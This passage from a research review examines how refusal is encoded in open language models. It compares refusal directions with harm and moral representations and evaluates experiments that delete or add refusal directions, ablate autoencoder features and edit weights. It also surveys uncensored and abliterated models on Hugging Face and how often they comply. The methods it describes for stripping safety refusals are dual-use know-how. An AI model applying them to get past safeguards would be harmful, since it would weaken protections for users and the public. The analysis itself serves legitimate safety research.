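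Deleting only the template markers after the instruction reduced refusals. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with the markers and 58.9% without them. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B. A template mismatch like the one in Fafuła's audit could therefore change refusal rates by itself.

Zhao and colleagues then designed a task in which adding the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction should change the reply in opposite ways if one represents harm and the other refusal, and they did. This is better evidence of separation than the groupings because it shows that each direction influences what the model writes. A later study only partly supports this result. Adding a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B reversed 33% of its replies in such a task, but an apparent effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared when the researcher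 matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random vectors.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's representation of harm leads to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents, such as violence or drugs, from the text that activates it most.

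Yeo and colleagues found the features that most affected refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. Some features appeared in all seven categories, and suppressing them made the models comply far more often. The researchers treated these shared features as refusal features and the remaining, category-specific ones as harm features. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features weakened them by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

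This result is consistent with many detectors of harm feeding a shared stage that produces the refusal. A single edit to that stage would then stop refusals of every kind, even though the model still detects each kind of harm separately. However, Yeo and colleagues began with features that already resembled the usual refusal direction, so they could have missed others. They also labeled features "harm" or "refusal" largely by whether the categories shared them, which is reasonable but doesn't independently test what a feature represents.

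The arrangement also appears to make it possible to remove one kind of refusal by suppressing its detector and leaving the shared stage alone. In Llama, however, suppressing only the category-specific features was largely ineffective.

### The moral subspace and the refusal direction in OLMo-3

A model could detect harm without using everything it has learned about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether refusal depends on that broader moral knowledge. Most of the work uses OLMo-3-7B, because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes copies of the model from many stages of training.

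To locate moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson used three collections of text: stories about moral choices, fables, and everyday statements about conduct. For each collection, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation on neutral text from the average on morally loaded text to get a direction, and called the space spanned by the three directions the moral subspace. This subspace formed early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity to its state at the end of pretraining was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps, and later rose to 0.999. The first stage of training after pretraining, on example conversations, rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and the later stages left it there.

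Refusal, by contrast, seems to have only a weak precursor in the base model. A refusal direction computed there had a cosine of 0.155 with the one in the finished chat model, above the 0.070 that random directions with a similar spread rarely exceed. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 late in pretraining, so the precursor was not getting closer to the finished direction.

Reblitz-Richardson finds a similarity between the base model and the chat model of 0.155 for refusal and 0.757 for the moral subspace. The study contrasts the 0.155 with a figure of 0.999 for the moral subspace, but that figure covers only pretraining, when the refusal precursor was just as stable, rising from 0.93 to 1.0. Comparing 0.155 with 0.757 may still exaggerate the difference, because refusal is measured at a chat-template marker that has little meaning to a model before chat training. The gap is still large,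 however, and it supports the view that a model acquires its moral knowledge from pretraining and its refusals mostly afterwards.

Different origins don't show that refusal ignores moral knowledge, since training could have connected the two. Nor is it enough that, at the last marker before the reply, the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to a direction for moral judgement (cosine 0.10). Reblitz-Richardson points out that activations at this position vary along only about 15 effective dimensions and that moral content is readable elsewhere, so some separation is likely there whatever refusal depends on. The study therefore turns to an interchange test, which copies information from one request into the processing of another:

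1. Write pairs of requests that are close in wording but differ in harm, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly.
2. Run the model on both requests and record its activations.
3. Run it on one request again, but substitute the activations from its partner, and measure how far the signal along the refusal direction moves just before the reply. This is the full effect.
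4. Repeat the substitution for only the part of the activations that lies within a chosen set of moral directions. The resulting movement, divided by the full effect, is the share that those directions transfer.
5. Widen the set and repeat. Do the same for the moral-judgement signal.

In the original run of 23 pairs, the full substitution moved the refusal signal by 0.0833. A substitution limited to the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by 0.0282, or 34% as much. Reblitz-Richardson widened the set further, using up to 16 directions along which moral and neutral text differ most. The following results combine the original pairs with 19 new ones.

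| Moral directions substituted | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Using more moral directions transferred more of the effect on moral judgement each time, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single harm direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as sixteen moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm and depends little on the rest of the model's moral knowledge.

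The negative half of that conclusion has more support than the positive half. If the harm direction transfers a third of the effect, the other two thirds come from something the study doesn't identify. It may be other harm-related information that one direction cannot capture, or incidental differences in wording within the pairs.

The sample is also too small to establish that the shares for judgement and refusal differ. A direct comparison gives a difference of 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs, but only 42 were available. The 19 new pairs replicate only the refusal figures, because both runs take their judgement figures from the same examples. On their own, the new pairs gave an indeterminate result.

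Several facts complicate the idea that refusal and moral judgement are separate. The test measures signals inside the model rather than replies, and OLMo-3 seldom refuses, declining only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one graded set. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral-judgement direction at one layer, refusals of a different set of harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions did not change the rate. The moral-judgement direction may carry moral judgement into the refusal decision, or it may overlap with the refusal mechanism in some other way.

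### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly the opposite result to OLMo-3. In an interchange test at a comparable depth, moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction transferred only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on broad moral content. At the same depth, OLMo-3's shares were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, much closer together than in the main test, which makes the contrast between the two models less sharp.

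If refusal and moral knowledge overlap more in Llama, removing refusal should disturb moral knowledge more there, and the study's weight edits fit this. Deleting the refusal direction from the weights reduced refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. Llama was also the only one of the three whose accuracy on moral questions fell further than random edits could explain. Whether refusal appears to separate cleanly from moral judgement therefore depends on which abliterated model is examined.

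Whether an edit removes refusal depends on the kind of edit as well as the model. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3's activations at one layer instead of changing its weights, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly complied with 17, and all of these replies were coherent. Intervening on what looks like the right direction can thus fail to remove refusal, even in a model where another edit removes it completely.

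In Qwen2.5-7B, moral directions transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal and a single harm direction transferred 0.38, so refusal in this model seems to depend on more than one harm signal. The study's 19 usable pairs were too few to determine whether refusal depends on moral content as broadly as moral judgement does.

Reblitz-Richardson has not run the interchange test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model's refusal direction resembles a harm direction, but this correlation does not show that harm causes the refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson began the written reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all 7 cases. When the reasoning began with an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 on a repeat. Refusal in a model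 like this depends partly on what it writes while reasoning, so an account based only on the activations just before the reply would be incomplete.

Reblitz-Richardson, the study's only author, treats OLMo-3 as the one model tested causally and the other three as a check on how far the result extends. The models differ in developer, architecture and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference makes refusal depend on broad moral knowledge in one model and on a narrow harm signal in another. A test that could separate these factors would use the same model and vary only its refusal training.

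## Laboratory attempts to remove one kind of refusal

The experiments above don't settle whether a maker can lift only one kind of refusal, such as refusals on political topics.

An edit can be selective in two ways. It might remove refusals of harmful requests but keep refusals unrelated to harm, such as those of incomplete questions. Or it might remove refusals about one harm, such as crime, but keep those about another, such as hate speech. Researchers have had some success in separating harm from other reasons for refusing, but much less in separating one harm from another.

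### What the angle between two directions predicts

If each kind of refusal has its own direction, the angle between two directions gives a first estimate of how selective an edit can be. Let a and b be two refusal directions of length one, with cosine similarity c. Deleting a from b leaves

b' = b − ca

The component of b' along b is b'·b = 1 − c², because b·b = 1 and a·b = c. If c is 0.5, 75% of b's strength remains, but only 19% remains if c is 0.9.

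In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request, using 32 prompts per category that a model should decline. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Deleting one direction would leave 64% to 84% of another's squared length, which suggests that an edit aimed at one category should do limited damage to refusal in the others.

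The typical range does not show the large difference between harms and other reasons for refusing. The following table shows the formula applied to the direction for requests that assist crime.

| Other kind of request | Cosine with the crime direction | Share left after deleting the crime direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.917 | 16% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.809 | 35% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.795 | 37% |
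| Questions with no definite answer | 0.573 | 67% |
| Tasks the model cannot perform | 0.480 | 77% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.411 | 83% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.402 | 84% |

By this estimate, an edit targeting crime refusals would also remove most of the hate speech signal but leave most of the signal for incomplete requests. Independent samples of prompts from any one of these categories gave directions with average cosines of at least 0.97, so chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences.

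The estimate has two weaknesses. A model that keeps 67% of a signal need not keep 67% of its refusals, since a small loss of signal may be enough to stop a refusal and a large one might not be. The cosines also depend on where the prompts come from. A direction computed from general safety prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four categories unrelated to harm, so deleting it would leave 90% to 98% of their signal. A direction computed from the safety prompts in another dataset, CoCoNot, had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the same four categories, so deleting it would leave 48% to 70%. The prompts for those categories also came from CoCoNot, so the higher cosines may partly reflect a shared writing style.

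### Adding and removing directions in three models

Joad and colleagues then tested the directions on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They first added each direction to the models' activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that a model would refuse half of each group before the change. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Nearly every direction had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals to only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

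The reasons the models gave differed more. When the researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations, such as being only an AI, in every refusal of a harmful request. Llama and Qwen still cited safety most often.

The addition test provides little evidence about selective removal, because several separate components can each cause refusal when increased enough, as in the earlier example of three signals that add up.

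The removal test by Joad and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is more relevant. It used 47 prompts from each category, all of which Gemma had originally refused. With the safety direction deleted, Gemma no longer refused any of the requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% in each of the other three categories unrelated to harm. Across those four categories, Llama refused 11% to 49% and Qwen refused 15% to 47%, but the researchers had chosen prompts that Gemma refused, so the other two models may have answered some of them before the edit.

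Gemma had originally refused all of these prompts, so the edit also removed 55% to 66% of its refusals unrelated to harm and was therefore only partly selective.

The main results for individual directions seem to contradict the collapse of safety refusals. To get these results, the researchers pooled prompts from all 11 categories and counted how many refusals each direction stopped. The direction from general safety prompts stopped only 1.8% in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Most of the other single-category directions also stopped few refusals, particularly in Gemma, where the most effective one, the crime direction, stopped 14.1%.

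Results in an appendix explain most of the conflict. A direction derived from a different selection of 32 harmful WildGuardMix prompts stopped 75.8% of refusals in Gemma, 60.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. In Gemma, it stopped 95.7% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories, close to the near-total loss of refusals in the earlier test. The researchers don't identify the direction they used in that test, but this one is the most likely candidate.

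The appendix also weakens a claim that Joad and colleagues use as evidence of a shared refusal core. According to the main results, a direction drawn equally from all 11 categories stopped 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. In the appendix, however, the Qwen figure comes from the WildGuardMix selection, and the other two come from the best of five runs of a recipe that filters the mixed prompts. The unfiltered equal mixture averaged only 45.8% in Gemma, 37.9% in Llama and 35.0% in Qwen.

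Some single directions remove refusals across many categories. The filtered recipe still stopped an average of 78.9% of refusals in Gemma and 65.5% in Llama. But an equal mixture of categories is neither necessary nor sufficient for this broad effect. Two directions computed from the same safety dataset, each from 32 harmful prompts, stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of the same Gemma refusals, so the choice of prompts within a category can matter more than the choice of category.

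The weak single-category results are therefore poor evidence for separate rules. A hate speech direction would support selective removal if it stopped only hate speech refusals. The one Joad and colleagues computed for Gemma stopped just 0.6% of refusals across the safety and content-policy categories, which include hate speech, so it barely worked even on hate speech.

The WildGuardMix selection is a better test because it clearly does remove safety refusals. The table gives the share of refusals that it stopped.

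| Model | Safety and content-policy requests | Requests unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |

The edit was fairly selective in Gemma, although the loss of 25.0% is well below the 55% to 66% in the earlier test, which used different prompts and possibly different directions. In Qwen, the same procedure removed three quarters of the refusals unrelated to harm. The Llama figures are harder to interpret because the researchers appear to have tested Llama on prompts that a smaller Qwen model had refused. If so, any prompt that Llama would have answered without the edit was counted as a refusal the edit stopped.

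### Harmful requests and requests for the system prompt

Deleting a direction affects every text whose activations extend along it. Sparse autoencoders, which Yeo and colleagues used to distinguish harm features from refusal features, allow a narrower edit. In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as

h ≈ k + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Each d is one feature's fixed direction, each s is that feature's strength on the current text, and k is a constant vector. A researcher can set the strengths of chosen features to zero and rebuild h from the rest. Apart from reconstruction error, this changes h only on texts where those features were active.

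In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used this method on Gemma-2-9B to separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals to disclose the system prompt and other internal rules. The directions for these two kinds of request had a cosine similarity of 0.25, so deleting one would leave about 94% of the other. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more active they were on each kind of request than on ordinary factual questions, and set the top 250 of roughly 16,000 to zero.

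| Features set to zero | Harmful requests refused | System-prompt requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Most active on harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Most active on system-prompt requests | 95% | 35% |

Each edit lowered refusal mainly in its intended category. Setting random features to zero left refusal rates unchanged, which rules out general damage from the autoencoder as the cause. The model also continued to answer all of the ordinary questions.

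It is less clear how much refusal the edits removed, because these percentages come from matching phrases. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, deflections (replies that change the subject without openly refusing) and neither. After the edit against harm refusals, it labelled 70% of replies to harmful requests as refusals, 5% as deflections and 25% as neither. For the system-prompt edit, refusals fell from 65% to 40% but deflections rose from 35% to 50%, so most of the lost refusals had become deflections.

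The judge model also scored how fully each reply complied, from 0 to 5. The harm edit raised the average on harmful requests by 0.85 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). The system-prompt edit raised the average on requests in its own category by only 0.20, with an interval that includes zero. The evidence for selective removal is stronger for harm refusals than for system-prompt refusals, where the edit mainly changed the wording of the replies.

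Selectivity also depended on which layer the researchers edited. At a later layer, setting the harm features to zero raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful requests, but also by 0.65 on system-prompt requests. The strongest of these features at that layer concerned apologies and warnings rather than procedures or chemicals. Both findings would be expected if separate detectors feed a shared mechanism for writing refusals. Khindkar and Povarova instead favour two distinct circuits, because the effects of the two edits appear at different depths, but separate detectors feeding a shared mechanism could also produce that pattern.

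The study used only 10 to 20 test prompts in each category. With 20 prompts, an observed rate of 55% has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%. The drop from 100% is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the study could have missed side effects in the other category, where the measured changes were small. It also grouped all harmful requests into one category, so it could not test whether refusals about weapons, for example, are separable from refusals about fraud.

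### Separating one harm from another

Yeo and colleagues compared seven kinds of harm. Suppressing the features common to all seven removed more refusals than suppressing the features specific to one category, even on requests from that category. If each kind of harm had its own independent rule, suppressing its specific features should have worked best on its own category.

An experiment that installs refusals gives a mirror image of selective removal. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to make models refuse more requests in one category of harm while still answering harmless ones. Their method, C-ΔΘ, has three steps:

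1. Append refusing and complying openings to harmful requests from the target category, and find the internal channels that contribute most to the difference in what the model writes next.
2. Train two copies of the model on those requests, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the weights attached to the selected channels.
3. Subtract the complying copy's weights from the refusing copy's, scale the difference and add it to the original.

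The new weights are θ' = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋), where θ₀, θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the original model, the refusing copy and the complying copy, and α is the strength of the edit. The edit changes less than 5% of the model's parameters.

It distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit for crime raised refusals of crime requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. But the edit also affected other kinds of requests. The next table shows refusal rates on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of requests that models are supposed to refuse.

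| Requests tested | Original | After the crime edit | After the health edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Hate speech and related | 76.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Health advice | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Legal advice and related | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sexual content and related | 67.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

The crime edit raised refusals of health requests more than the edit designed for health did (90% versus 80%), but the health set seems to contain only ten prompts, so the difference would be a single reply. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger, since each of the five edits raised refusals in every category tested. The pattern also appeared in Gemma-3-4B, though less evenly, where refusals of legal requests rose from 30% to 95% after the crime edit but only to 55% after the hate speech edit.

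One possible cause is that the categories use many of the same channels. Kasliwal and colleagues measured the overlap between two categories by dividing the number of channels selected for both by the number selected for at least one. Each category's set held 20% of the available channels, so random sets would have scored about 0.11. The average was 0.571, which means that about 73% of the channels in one set were also in the other.

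Part of that overlap may arise because the researchers used the same refusing and complying openings for every category, so some shared channels may simply process phrases such as "I cannot". The choice of channels also explains only part of the result. In Gemma-3-4B, refusals of crime requests rose from 34.8% to 90.8% when the researchers edited the most relevant channels, but they also rose to 79.8% when the researchers edited the least relevant ones.

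Another reason for the spillover is that each edit used training requests from one category, with no penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the others. When choosing the edit's strength, Kasliwal and colleagues checked that the model still answered harmless requests, but not that its behaviour on other harms stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows how refusal training spreads by default. An edit with a penalty for changing other categories might spread less. The results also come from a single random seed.

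Adding refusal to a model is not the exact reverse of removing it. Strengthening a stage that all refusals share would increase every kind of refusal, but someone could still try to weaken a single detector. Results from Yeo and colleagues suggest that this is difficult in Llama.

Kasliwal and colleagues compared their edit with conditional steering, which adds a refusal direction while the model runs, but only when a classifier flags the request. With conditional steering, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for crime requests rose to 81.8%, and it refused 1.8% of harmless requests. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B refused 48.6% of harmless requests under the same method. Even when conditional steering works, its selectivity comes from the classifier, so it isn't evidence that the model's own refusals are separable.

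### Comparing requests on the same subject

A direction computed from one category of requests may reflect their subject as well as how the model responds to them. Joad and colleagues found that subject alone could not explain the differences between their categories, because each covered many subjects and all 11 included requests about politics and law. They also had a language model rewrite safety requests to keep the subject but make the natural reply "I am not able to do that". When they added a direction computed from the rewritten prompts, 26 of 50 refusals cited a lack of ability, up from 6. Two other rewrites of the safety prompts had no such effect, so the directions seem to depend only partly on the reason for refusing.

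An obvious way to keep the topic out of a refusal direction is to compare harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. The subtraction should then cancel the topic and leave the refusal. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried this with Qwen 3.5 2B. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote matching harmless prompts for each category, such as questions about defensive security for hacking. Petrov also computed a second set of directions using 400 general harmless prompts that were not deliberately matched.

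The original model refused all ten test requests. Deleting the unmatched directions stopped all ten refusals at six layers. Deleting the matched directions left nine or ten of the refusals in place at every layer and strength that Petrov reports.

Petrov's explanation is that most of the length of an unmatched difference comes from the subject. The matched differences were about a tenth as long, and on this account deleting them changed the activations too little to matter. But that depends on whether the tool first scales each direction to length one, which Petrov does not state. The standard edit does this, so a short difference and a long one that point the same way have the same effect.

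If the tool did scale the directions, the matched ones must have pointed somewhere less useful. The difference between matched prompts is small, so random variation makes up more of it and could turn the direction away from refusal. Petrov's comparison gives limited support for this. A version of the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with 18 pairs of refused and answered requests on the same subjects, while the unmatched ones had 0.69, a small gap for such a large difference in effect.

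The result comes from one small model with an unusual architecture. The two edits used different harmless prompts, but they also removed different numbers of directions, seven in the unmatched edit and nine in the matched one. Petrov also did not test selective removal. Each edit deleted the directions for all categories together, and the ten test requests came from across those categories. Even if the matched directions had worked, the experiment would not have shown whether someone could remove only the refusals about hacking.

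A refusal direction can still work when the harmless prompts used to compute it closely resemble the unsafe ones. XSTest's prompts are similar in this way, and a direction that Joad and colleagues computed from them was among their most effective in Qwen-7B. According to their appendix, it stopped 96.8% of safety and content-policy refusals, although the main results give a lower overall figure. The edit was not selective, because it also stopped 81.1% of refusals unrelated to harm.

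Separability may also depend on how a developer trains refusals. Khindkar and Povarova cite Alagharu and colleagues, who fine-tuned with special tokens that mark the category of each refusal. Alagharu and colleagues found separable directions for the categories and could use these directions to control several kinds of refusal. Training without such labels does less to encourage a model to represent the categories separately.

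## Surveys of uncensored models on public repositories

Surveys of public repositories cover the derivatives that people publish and download, whereas the researchers in the experiments above made their own edits. The surveys count different things, and only one of the two main surveys tested how the models behave.

### Counting derivatives

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered". Excluding image generators, speech systems and similar models left 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts as of September 2025.

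Some of those terms also match models that nobody has uncensored. "Roleplay", for example, describes a use rather than a modification. "Freed" occurs in the name of FreedomIntelligence, one of the leading accounts in the results, so the search may have picked up that account's models because of the publisher's name. Sokhansanj's filter removed the wrong types of model but kept doubtful cases and did not check whether anyone had altered the remaining models.

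For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific makers. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates, and 30% were rejected as false positives. Nobody compared GPT-5's labels with human ones, so the error rate of the final count is unknown. The rejections still suggest that a count based only on search terms could be much too high.

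| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories matching the search terms | 8,608 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | January 2024 to March 2026 | Derivatives | 3,471 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of derivatives | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |

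Keyword searches can also miss derivatives whose names don't indicate that they are uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, started from a small set of known examples and used a neural network to find others through the links between models. According to 10a Labs, the study identified about 11,000 uncensored models.

The figure of over 6,000 abliterated models probably includes many copies. 10a Labs found that other users had uploaded an average of 2.4 compressed (quantised) copies of each derivative. If the same ratio holds for abliterated models, 6,000 listings would represent about 1,800 separate edits.

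Copies don't explain all of the growth from about 600 abliterated models in 2024. Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new base models. Heretic, the automated removal tool, was released late that year. Makers published about 89 new derivatives a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

Counts of published models cannot show which original models have restrictions that are hard to remove. Derivatives of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of the repositories Sokhansanj surveyed before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards. Sokhansanj suggests that people making uncensored models found Phi's restrictions hard to remove, perhaps because its training for reasoning embeds them more deeply. But the share would also fall if those people had lost interest in Phi, and failed edits tend to go unpublished.

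### Makers and copiers

The best-known figure on concentration among producers has changed meaning as people repeated it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* cites Sokhansanj as finding that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the models. Sokhansanj's abstract instead attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5%, and the results section attributes 60.6% of downloads to the top five accounts. The results section must be right, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone had 85.8% of downloads.

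Models are less concentrated than downloads. The top 20 accounts host 54% of the repositories, and the largest, mradermacher, hosts 18.5%. That account mostly converts other people's models, often at users' request, so its size is weak evidence of who removes refusals.

10a Labs separated accounts that make uncensored models from those that copy them, and found that only 24% of makers also publish compressed copies. Of at least 1,055 makers, 61% had published a single derivative, and the 22 most active had produced 31% of the total. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, so copying is far more concentrated than making.

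The account huihui-ai, which made both of the derivatives in Fafuła's audit, produced 192 of the 3,471 derivatives, or about 6%. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of its derivatives. A researcher who picked at random from all the derivatives and copies would therefore get one of huihui-ai's edits about one time in six. Several models in the sample would look independent but come from the same maker's procedure.

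Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because Hugging Face counts a new download whenever someone sets up the same model on another machine. The recorded downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, which lacked figures for about 10% of its repositories, total 43 million. That is only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Compliance in a sample of 20 derivatives

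Sokhansanj tested 20 derivatives and five originals on about 50 unsafe requests. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them. A judge model then labelled each response as full compliance, partial compliance, a type of refusal, or an error or nonsense. Both full and partial compliance counted towards the compliance rate.

The preprint of September 2025 reported average compliance of 74.1% for the derivatives and 18.8% for the originals. The peer-reviewed version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), published a month later, reported 80.0% and 19.2%. The preprint's judge was a DeepSeek model, which agreed with Sokhansanj's labels on 89.0% of 300 responses when asked only whether the response complied. The published version's judge was GPT-5, which agreed on 99.7%. The later figures are therefore more reliable, although Sokhansanj was the only human labeller.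 Readers who need the exact figures may want to check the two-page notice about the article that Sokhansanj published in the same journal in January 2026.

A compliance rate of 80% can include responses that weren't dangerous. The rate counts partial compliance, which includes answers too vague to be useful, and in the preprint's results the derivatives complied fully with only about 64% of requests on average. Nearly half of the requests test Chinese regulations. Some of those involve fraud or hacking, but others ask for political speech that is legal in many countries.

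The 20 tested derivatives also differ from the wider population. Llama derivatives make up about half of the 8,608 repositories, but only three of the tested models have Llama in their names. These three complied with 57%, 47% and 35% of requests in the preprint, all well below the average. The smallest model tested has 14 billion parameters, while the most common size on Hugging Face is about 8 billion. Sokhansanj calls the results indicative and argues that the sample covers the main families, but a sample with more Llama models might have had a much lower average.

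The gap between the two averages does not isolate the effect of removing refusals, because most of the derivatives have no matching original in the test. Judging by the models' names, only four do, and the preprint gives their individual results.

| Original | Original's compliance | Derivative | Derivative's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12% | Abliterated | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12% | Abliterated, then trained further | 96% |
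| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | Abliterated | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | "Uncensored" | 59% |

The three Qwen2.5 derivatives gained 63 to 84 percentage points, so the edits clearly had a large effect on them. The DeepSeek derivative gained only 18 points over its own original. Comparing it with the average original would suggest a gain of 40 points, but more than half of that would come from its own original being more permissive than average. With about 50 requests, the 18-point gain could be partly or wholly due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 38 points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent.

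Sokhansanj also used one program to run all five originals and another to run the 12 of the 20 derivatives that were in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Most GGUF files are compressed. Fafuła's discarded pilot showed that such differences can produce effects that look like those of the edit. They make small differences between derivatives hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain a jump from 12% to 82%, and the Qwen2.5-32B derivative with that result was not a GGUF file.

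Sokhansanj describes the modifications as "surgical", meaning that they remove safety constraints but preserve performance on harmless tasks. The test included no harmless tasks. The evidence for the claim is that only 2.6% of the derivatives' responses were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, compared with none of the originals'. These low rates rule out frequent breakdowns but not a moderate loss of skill, and they don't measure honesty or moral judgement.

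Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as those for fraud, rose from almost zero to over 75%. It rose least for requests involving bias, and the derivatives still complied with these less often than with other kinds. This is roughly what the separate-rules view predicts, if makers' examples cover fraud better than prejudice. Sokhansanj similarly suggests that people who build uncensoring datasets have other priorities.

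But a model can fail to comply without refusing. A derivative that no longer refuses might still dispute a false stereotype it is asked to defend, because it has learned that the stereotype is false. The judge would probably count that answer as non-compliance. The lower score for bias could therefore reflect the model's remaining knowledge or moral judgement rather than a remaining rule, and the compliance rates do not show which.

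### Abliteration and fine-tuning

Abliterated models now outnumber models uncensored by other methods on Hugging Face, according to a WXXI News report on research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives no full breakdown by method, and 21% of its derivatives have no indication of how they were made. It attributes 54% of the new derivatives in early 2026 to Heretic. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for makers who fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out.

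Fine-tunes may still be more widely used than abliterated models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Hartford's Dolphin family, which began as fine-tunes on filtered data, powers 30% of them, while huihui-ai's models power about 7%. 10a Labs credits Dolphin's lead mainly to its place in the default catalogue of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The number of these projects also began growing faster in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, so growth seems to depend more on how easily developers can install a model than on how many derivatives exist.

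Neither survey compares compliance by method, but the names in Sokhansanj's preprint allow a rough comparison.

| Method suggested by the name or description | Models | Average compliance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration only | 9 | 67% | 35% to 84% |
| "Uncensored" only, probably fine-tuned | 3 | 75% | 59% to 84% |
| Abliteration and further training | 4 | 83% | 57% to 96% |
| Merges and unclear cases | 4 | 80% | 59% to 96% |

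The ranges overlap too much to rank the methods. Two of the three probable fine-tunes are versions of WizardLM, whose makers may have had fewer refusals to remove than someone editing a recent Llama model. The two lowest scores in the abliteration group come from Llama derivatives, so that group's average may partly reflect the models that were abliterated.

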